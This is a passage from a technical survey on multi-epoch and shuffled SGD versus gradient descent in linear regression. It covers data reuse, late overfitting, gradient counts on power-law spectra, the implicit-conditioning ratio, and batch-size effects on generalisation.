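(I − γĤ)² − γ²C/(n − 1), where C = (1/n)Σ_i (x_ix_iᵀ)² − Ĥ².

The matrix C has no negative eigenvalues. The correction arises because the second step of an epoch can't use the same example as the first. Repeating an example helps less, since the first step has already reduced its error. For inputs whose squared length is close to tr H, the corrections over an epoch add up to extra movement of about γ·tr H/2 in the directions that SGD learns slowly, which is 8% at γ = 1/(6·tr H).

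The difference is much larger on the problem where one pass beats GD. Shuffling also predicts better than sampling with replacement there, a possibility that Zou and colleagues left open. The first shuffled epoch is exactly one-pass SGD, which leaves an excess risk of about 0.00005 times the signal variance in the noiseless example with m = 10 and γ = 1/2. After the same number of steps, GD leaves an excess risk of about 0.009 times the signal variance, and SGD with replacement leaves at least as much.

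How well each method reduces the training error is a separate matter, and there shuffling was long at a theoretical disadvantage. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, removed it. Let L bound the curvature of every per-example loss, D be the distance from the start to a minimiser, and s² be the mean squared length of the per-example gradients at that minimiser. For γ up to 1/L, the average iterate of K shuffled epochs has a training loss above the minimum of at most, up to constants,

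D²/(γnK) + min(1, γnL)·γs².

The bound for with-replacement SGD has 1 in place of the minimum. Earlier guarantees for shuffling required γ to be below about 1/(nL), far smaller than the stepsizes people use.

In Liu's result, shuffling has no advantage when the model can interpolate, because s is then zero and the two bounds coincide. Even without interpolation, the bounds differ only when γ is below 1/(nL). They are worst-case bounds on training loss, so they do not conflict with the large gap in excess risk above.

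### Between one pass and gradient descent

Wu and colleagues remark in their 2026 comparison that multi-epoch SGD is no worse than either one-pass SGD or GD. If it stops after one epoch, it is one-pass SGD. If its stepsize shrinks while the number of epochs grows in proportion, it approaches gradient flow, because the weights barely move within an epoch and the n updates add up to one small GD step. In the problem with inputs 1 and 0, when the stepsize times the number of steps is 1, one epoch at stepsize 0.5 leaves 0.5 of the initial error, ten epochs at 0.05 leave 0.599, and gradient flow leaves 0.607.

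Multi-epoch SGD has both one-pass SGD and GD as limits. Since each of these beats the other on some problems, multi-epoch SGD would dominate both, and ridge regression too. With-replacement SGD has only the GD limit.

This limiting argument assumes that the stepsize and number of epochs are chosen well for each problem, and matching GD may take a very large number of epochs. It does not cover the usual runs, which use a handful of epochs at a moderate stepsize. Wu and colleagues ask whether multi-epoch SGD also dominates the better of the two methods. The same argument shows that it is never worse, so the question is whether it beats both by a power of n on some problem. They also ask whether some other way of reusing data would be even better. Both questions appear to remain open.

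A natural candidate is a problem with both a strong direction in front of a long tail, which GD learns badly, and a weak signal that needs many passes. But a second epoch can undo what the first achieved, even without label noise. In the example with m = 10 and γ = 1/2, the first weight falls short of its true value by only 0.7% after one epoch, but the tail weights still reproduce part of every training label, about 10% on average. When SGD returns to the training examples, its predictions therefore overshoot, and it lowers the first weight. By the end of a reshuffled second epoch, that weight falls short by about 10%, and the excess risk has risen from 0.00005 to about 0.0097. Further epochs bring the excess risk to 0.0083, the same as that of ŵ.

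Larger stepsizes make a second step on the same example more harmful. In Ranade and Sahai's one-example problem, the best single step reduces the test error to 0.09. Repeating that step multiplies the prediction error on the training example by −9 and, by their formulas, raises the test error to about 74.

### When extra passes help

For decades, the theory of least squares suggested that a single pass was enough, although practitioners routinely made several. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*, explained part of the mismatch. They studied with-replacement SGD with a constant stepsize and averaged iterates, under the capacity and source conditions with exponents a and r. The problems they call hard are those with r below (a−1)/(2a), where one pass falls short of the best possible rate. On a subset of these,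 they proved that about

n^((a−1−2ar)/(1+2ar))

passes achieve that rate.

For a = 2 and r = 0.1, that is n^0.43 passes, or about 50 at 10,000 examples and 370 at a million, ignoring constant factors. The paper's example of a hard problem is learning a function that jumps from −1 to 1 using features whose combinations are all continuous. The proof also needs a condition on how large individual inputs can be. Where this condition is too weak, extra passes still improve the rate but may not make it optimal.

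Lin and colleagues later gave matching upper and lower bounds for Gaussian inputs with eigenvalues i^(−a). They take w* to be random, with expected signal variance i^(−b) in the i-th direction, so a larger b means an easier signal; b corresponds to 1 + 2ar. Their models have M weights and use M random projections of the inputs, which adds an error of order M^(1−b) that training cannot remove. When M is large enough to ignore this error, one pass has an excess risk of order n^(−(b−1)/a). If 1 < b < a, with-replacement SGD with a halving stepsize improves this to n^(−(b−1)/b), using about n^(a/b−1) passes. Both rates omit logarithmic factors. If b lies between a and a + 1, their analysis shows no improvement in the rate over one pass.

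Their simulations used a = 2, b = 1.5, 10,000 input dimensions and up to 1,000 weights. The fitted exponents were close to the predicted −0.25 for one pass and −0.33 for many. The runs went through the examples in sequence, once per epoch, while the theorem assumes random draws. The close match suggests that using sequential passes instead of random draws hardly affects the rates on this spectrum, which lacks the kind of gap that makes GD do worse than SGD.

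The next table uses their formulas for the same exponents and n = 10,000. Let T be the stepsize times the number of steps. The missed signal is then T^(−1/4), and label noise adds T^(1/2)/n. The table sets the stepsize and all constants to 1 and leaves out logarithms and sampling noise, so only the pattern in its values is meaningful.

| Passes | Missed signal | Label noise | Total, reused data | Total, as many steps on fresh data |
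|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.316 | 0.334 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.010 |

Reused and fresh examples reduce the missed signal equally well, but label noise averages out only over fresh ones. The gain from extra passes is therefore modest at this sample size, about 20% at best. It grows with n because extra passes also improve the exponent.

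Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, analyse shuffled epochs directly. They ask how many times larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to match K epochs, when both methods use their best constant stepsize and output the last iterate. In their first setting the dimension is fixed, all eigenvalues are bounded away from zero, and n grows, so the model cannot interpolate. As long as K is much smaller than log n, K epochs are worth K times the data. Once K is much larger, the gain levels off at

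tr H/(4λ_d·d) · log n,

where λ_d is the smallest eigenvalue. With equal eigenvalues, this is only about 3.5 at a million examples.

Reusing data helps in this setting mostly by reducing the noise that a constant stepsize leaves in the last iterate. A smaller γ would reduce this noise, but SGD would then not finish learning the slowest direction in one pass. More epochs allow a smaller γ, until the remaining error is the σ²d/n due to label noise. A decreasing stepsize removes most of the noise from the stepsize within one pass, and Yan and colleagues note that the gain from reuse is then at most of order λ_1/λ_d, however large n is.

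Their second setting is closer to overparameterised regression. Each input is a multiple of one coordinate vector, and there is no label noise. The i-th coordinate has probability proportional to i^(−(a−c)) and squared size i^(−c), with a − c > 1, so the eigenvalues are proportional to i^(−a). K epochs again do as well as one pass over K times as much data, up to about n^(c/(a−c)) epochs. Beyond that, SGD has learned the coordinates in the training set, and the remaining error comes from coordinates missing from it, which reuse cannot recover. In simulations with a = 4.5, c = 1 and 100,000 dimensions, the gain grew like n^0.279, close to the predicted n^(2/7). Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters on up to 2 billion tokens for 100 epochs. Early epochs helped nearly as much as fresh text, and with larger datasets the returns fell only after more epochs.

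### Late overfitting

In the table above, the risk falls and then rises when SGD reuses data, but only falls when the data are fresh. Paquette and colleagues saw the same contrast in the simulations mentioned earlier, which used d = 2,000 independent standard normal inputs, a w* of length 1 and label noise with standard deviation 0.2. They ran with-replacement SGD on training sets of increasing size and compared the results after equal numbers of steps. As n grew, the training error rose and the population risk fell, and both approached the curves for fresh data.

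For fresh data, the Gaussian recursion shows why no late rise occurs in this problem. Each step replaces the excess risk R with

(1 − 2γ + γ²(d + 2))R + γ²σ²d,

so R moves steadily towards a fixed level. At γ = 1/(6·tr H), that level is about 0.0036, while the run starts at 1. The risk could rise only if the signal were so weak that the run started below this level.

On a fixed training set, the run moves toward ŵ instead, and the late rise in risk depends on how much worse ŵ is than a well-stopped run. Large-sample formulas for this problem give the excess risk of ŵ and of tuned ridge regression, which GD with a good stopping time roughly matches. With 1,000 examples, these risks are 0.54 and 0.53, so stopping early gains almost nothing because most of the error comes from signal that the data do not reveal. With 1,900 examples, just below the dimension, they are about 0.82 and 0.21. With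 4,000 examples, the model can no longer interpolate, and the risks are 0.040 for least squares and 0.037 for tuned ridge regression. Late overfitting is therefore worst when n is close to d, where an exact fit requires large weights.

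## What sampling noise costs and saves in computation

At the same stepsize and number of steps, GD predicts at least as well on average as with-replacement SGD, but one GD step on 10,000 examples requires as many per-example gradients as 10,000 SGD steps. Zou and colleagues proved GD's per-step advantage in 2022 and showed in the same paper that SGD can reach the same risk rate with fewer gradients.

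### Steps and gradients on power-law spectra

Their comparison uses eigenvalues i^(-(1+r)) with r > 0 and a random w* whose weights all have the same variance. Let T be the stepsize times the number of steps. Up to constants, the excess risk of GD is at most

T^(-r/(1+r)) + T^(1/(1+r))/n.

The errors from missed signal and fitted label noise balance at T = n, where the risk is of order n^(-r/(1+r)). GD can keep a constant stepsize, so it reaches T = n in about n steps, which require n² per-example gradients.

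SGD follows GD's path on average, so it also needs T = n. Its last iterate also has a fluctuation error of about γσ²·tr H/2 at this stage of training. For r = 1 the target risk is n^(-1/2), so γ can be at most of order n^(-1/2). At that stepsize, reaching T = n takes n^1.5 steps. For other values of r, the bound requires γ to be below both n^(-r/(1+r)) and n^(-1/2), up to logarithms. The n^(-1/2) limit comes from the mismatch between the sample covariance and H, and it is the smaller of the two when r < 1.

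| Spectrum | Target risk | SGD's stepsize | GD's gradients | SGD's gradients | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i^(-1.5) | n^(-1/3) | n^(-1/2) | n² | n^1.5 | n^0.5 |
| i^(-2) | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/2) | n² | n^1.5 | n^0.5 |
| i^(-4) | n^(-3/4) | n^(-3/4) | n² | n^1.75 | n^0.25 |

SGD needs fewer gradient computations than full-batch gradient descent by a factor of n^min(0.5, 1/(1+r)). The paper's introduction gives the larger of the two exponents, but its gradient counts give the smaller. Faster decay makes the saving smaller, because the target risk is lower and SGD needs smaller steps to reach it.

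The table leaves out large logarithmic factors. For r = 1, the full bound for SGD is n^1.5·log^3.5(n) gradients. At n = 10,000, the logarithmic factor is about 2,400, while the saving without it is only √n = 100. The bound for SGD is therefore 2.4 billion gradients, 24 times GD's 100 million. If the constants are equal, the bound shows a saving only above about two billion examples.

Zou and colleagues also counted steps and gradients in simulation, on the two problems with n = 128 from their risk comparison. For each target risk, they tuned the stepsize of both methods and recorded the fewest steps and gradients needed to reach it. SGD needed more steps than GD but fewer gradients. At n = 128 the bound for i^(-2) allows SGD about 22 times as many gradients as GD, so it is far too pessimistic there. Because the experiment used only one sample size, it cannot test the exponents.

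Many of the gradients SGD needs in these counts come from keeping the stepsize constant and using the last iterate. With the halving schedule that Lin and colleagues analyse, SGD needs about n·log²n gradients for the same signal and spectrum i^(-2), or just under a million at n = 10,000, ignoring constants. One pass of SGD achieves the same rate, up to logarithms, with n gradients, while GD still needs about n².

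SGD saves just as much computation when the signal is harder and extra passes help. With the exponents a = 2 and b = 1.5 from the previous section, the best rate requires T of about n^(4/3). At n = 10,000, that is about 215,000 gradients for with-replacement SGD, ignoring logarithmic factors, and 2.15 billion for GD.

### The implicit-conditioning ratio

SGD has the advantage when a few eigenvalues dominate, as in power-law spectra. Paquette and colleagues measure this advantage on a given dataset by counting epochs, where an epoch is n gradients for either method. Let μ_max and μ_min be the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of XXᵀ, and let μ_avg be the average of all n eigenvalues, which equals the mean squared length of the training inputs.

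The largest eigenvalue limits GD's stepsize. In the slowest direction, each GD step therefore removes a fraction of about μ_min/μ_max of the error, and GD needs on the order of κ = μ_max/μ_min epochs to converge. Momentum, which adds a fixed fraction of the previous change in the weights to each step, reduces this to √κ, the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients. SGD's stepsize depends on the length of single inputs and so on μ_avg. Over an epoch, its n steps remove a fraction of about μ_min/μ_avg, and SGD needs on the order of κ̄ = μ_avg/μ_min epochs. The implicit-conditioning ratio compares SGD with GD that uses momentum:

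κ̄/√κ = μ_avg/√(μ_max·μ_min).

A value below 1 favours SGD, up to constant factors. Against GD without momentum, the ratio is κ̄/κ = μ_avg/μ_max, which never exceeds 1.

Suppose that n = 10,000, one eigenvalue is 100 and the others are 1. Then κ̄ = 1.01, κ = 100 and κ̄/√κ = 0.101, so SGD needs about a tenth as many epochs as GD with momentum and a hundredth as many as plain GD. The one large eigenvalue forces GD to take small steps in all 10,000 directions, but it hardly affects SGD's step size, which depends on the length of a typical input.

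If all the eigenvalues are equal, the ratio is 1 and the comparison depends on the constants. GD then reaches ŵ in one step, because a single stepsize suits every direction. With-replacement SGD can fit each example exactly when it draws it, but after one epoch it has not drawn about 37% of the examples. It needs about nine epochs to reduce the training error by a factor of 10,000. If half the eigenvalues are 100 and half are 1, the ratio rises to 5 and GD with momentum has a clear advantage.

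Paquette and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Gaussian data. They used both the raw pixels and random features, which multiply the pixels by a random matrix and apply a simple nonlinear function. The eigenvalues they list give these ratios.

| Data | Examples | Features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels | 60,000 | 784 | 0.13 |
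| MNIST, random features | 60,000 | 452 | 0.004 |
| MNIST, random features | 60,000 | 5,551 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 50,000 | 3,072 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 50,000 | 452 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 50,000 | 5,551 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian | 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian | 2,000 | 1,930 | 27 |
| Gaussian | 2,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 |

All the image datasets favour SGD, and they have the large outlier eigenvalues that make GD slow. But they also have many more examples than features, which alone lowers the ratio, because most of the n eigenvalues are then zero and reduce the average. The Gaussian data with 100 features have no outliers, yet their ratio is only 0.05. None of the image models in the table can interpolate arbitrary labels, so they are weak evidence about SGD's speed where benign overfitting occurs.

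The earlier example with 100 eigenvalues of 1/100 and 10⁸ tiny ones allows benign overfitting. At n = 10,000, XXᵀ has 100 eigenvalues near 100 and 9,900 near 1. The ratio is about 0.2, so SGD has the advantage. For the spectrum i^(-2), μ_max is about n and μ_min is of order 1/n, so the ratio is of order 1 for any n.

The ratio describes the final approach to ŵ, which often doesn't matter for prediction. In the example with 100 large eigenvalues, GD's risk levels off long before GD fits the labels, and in the i^(-2) example, fitting them makes predictions worse. The number of gradients needed to reach a given risk is therefore a better measure of the computation needed for learning.

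### What larger batches buy

If the hardware can compute many gradients at once, the number of steps matters too. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* shows that, for a fixed stepsize schedule and number of steps, a batch of B distinct examples scales the fluctuation error by

(n − B)/(B(n − 1)).

This is close to 1/B for small batches and zero for the full batch. The rest of the risk does not change. So doubling both the batch and the stepsize while halving the number of steps keeps T and the gradient count the same, and keeps the fluctuation error the same up to logarithmic factors. Larger batches therefore reduce the number of steps without requiring more gradients, but only until the stepsize reaches the limit for GD.

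That happens at a batch of about n·μ_avg/μ_max examples. *Trajectory of Mini-Batch Momentum* (Lee, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) traces this threshold to *The Power of Interpolation*. In the example with one eigenvalue of 100, the threshold is about 100 examples. For the spectrum i^(-2) it is below 2, so a GD step can move only slightly further than an SGD step, although it takes n times as much computation.

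Momentum raises the batch-size threshold. For Gaussian inputs and similar data, Lee and colleagues prove that mini-batch SGD with momentum converges as fast as full-batch momentum, up to a constant, once B/n exceeds the implicit-conditioning ratio. In the example with one outlier, this requires batches of about 1,000, or 3,600 with the parameters they propose. With smaller batches, momentum does not improve SGD's convergence rate.

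Varying the batch size can also reduce the fluctuation error without computing more gradients. Noise from a step matters more when later steps have little chance to remove it, so the best batch size at each step is proportional to the square root of that step's remaining effect on the final risk. In simulations with 512 examples, 512 steps and an average batch of 8, this rule reduced the fluctuation error by 34% compared with constant batches, while starting with small batches and ending with large ones increased it by 18%. The rule requires the population covariance, which one would have to estimate in practice.

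### When speed looks like regularisation

Paquette and colleagues warn that every experiment has a finite compute budget, so SGD may reach a lower population risk simply because it optimises faster. This effect can be large even in linear regression, where SGD's noise can only increase the risk. The table compares one SGD run with two GD runs for the spectrum i^(-2), n = 10,000 and a random w* whose weights have equal variance, with a signal variance of σ². It uses the same approximations as before.

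| Run | Steps | Stepsize | Gradients | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With-replacement SGD | 100,000 | 0.0101 | 100,000 | 0.024σ² |
| GD with the same number of gradients | 10 | best constant | 100,000 | 0.10σ² |
| GD with the same steps and stepsize | 100,000 | 0.0101 | 1 billion | 0.015σ² |

Sampling noise raises SGD's risk by more than half, from 0.015σ² to 0.024σ². But after ten epochs each, SGD has only a quarter of GD's risk, because ten GD steps learn little beyond the first few directions. A reader who compares them only at equal epochs could easily mistake this advantage for a regularising effect of the noise.

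Because SGD optimises faster per epoch, it can also appear to generalise worse. After 10,000 epochs with a stepsize of 0.1, GD is close to its best stopping time on this problem. SGD with the same stepsize and number of epochs has taken 10,000 times as many steps, and the label noise it has fitted adds at least about 0.3σ² to its risk. GD would overfit just as badly if it took as many steps.

An experiment that isolates the effect of SGD's noise must vary only the batch size and keep the training set, starting point, stepsize schedule, number of steps and choice of output fixed. GD then computes far more gradients than SGD. Finding which method can reach the lowest risk requires a separate experiment, in which each method has its own stepsize and stopping time, chosen on held-out data, and GD runs long enough for its risk to stop improving. Comparing methods at equal epochs tests which one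 uses computation more efficiently. GD with momentum can fairly be included in that comparison, but it can't replace plain GD in the equal-step experiment because it follows a different path.

*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020) applied these distinctions to neural networks. It compared batch sizes at equal epochs, at equal steps and with unlimited compute, and tuned the stepsize for each batch size. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 steps reached a test accuracy of 94.9% with batches of 2,048 and 92.5% with batches of 16,384, although the larger batches used eight times as many gradients. In these experiments, large batches could reach a lower training loss and still predict worse, so slow optimisation cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that noise regularises some nonlinear networks.

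The stepsize search has to target test accuracy, because the stepsize that minimises training loss can be quite different. Smith and colleagues found that, with batches of 64, training for 128 times as many epochs reduced the best stepsize for training loss by a factor of 16, but the best one for test accuracy by only a factor of 2.

The benefit of sampling noise may also depend on reusing data. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) reports that small batches gave no advantage beyond computation in experiments where neural networks saw only fresh examples, as in one-pass SGD. Lowering the noise partway through a high-noise run soon brought its loss curve onto that of a low-noise run. Networks trained at different noise levels also learned similar functions. These results match the behaviour of one-pass SGD in linear regression.
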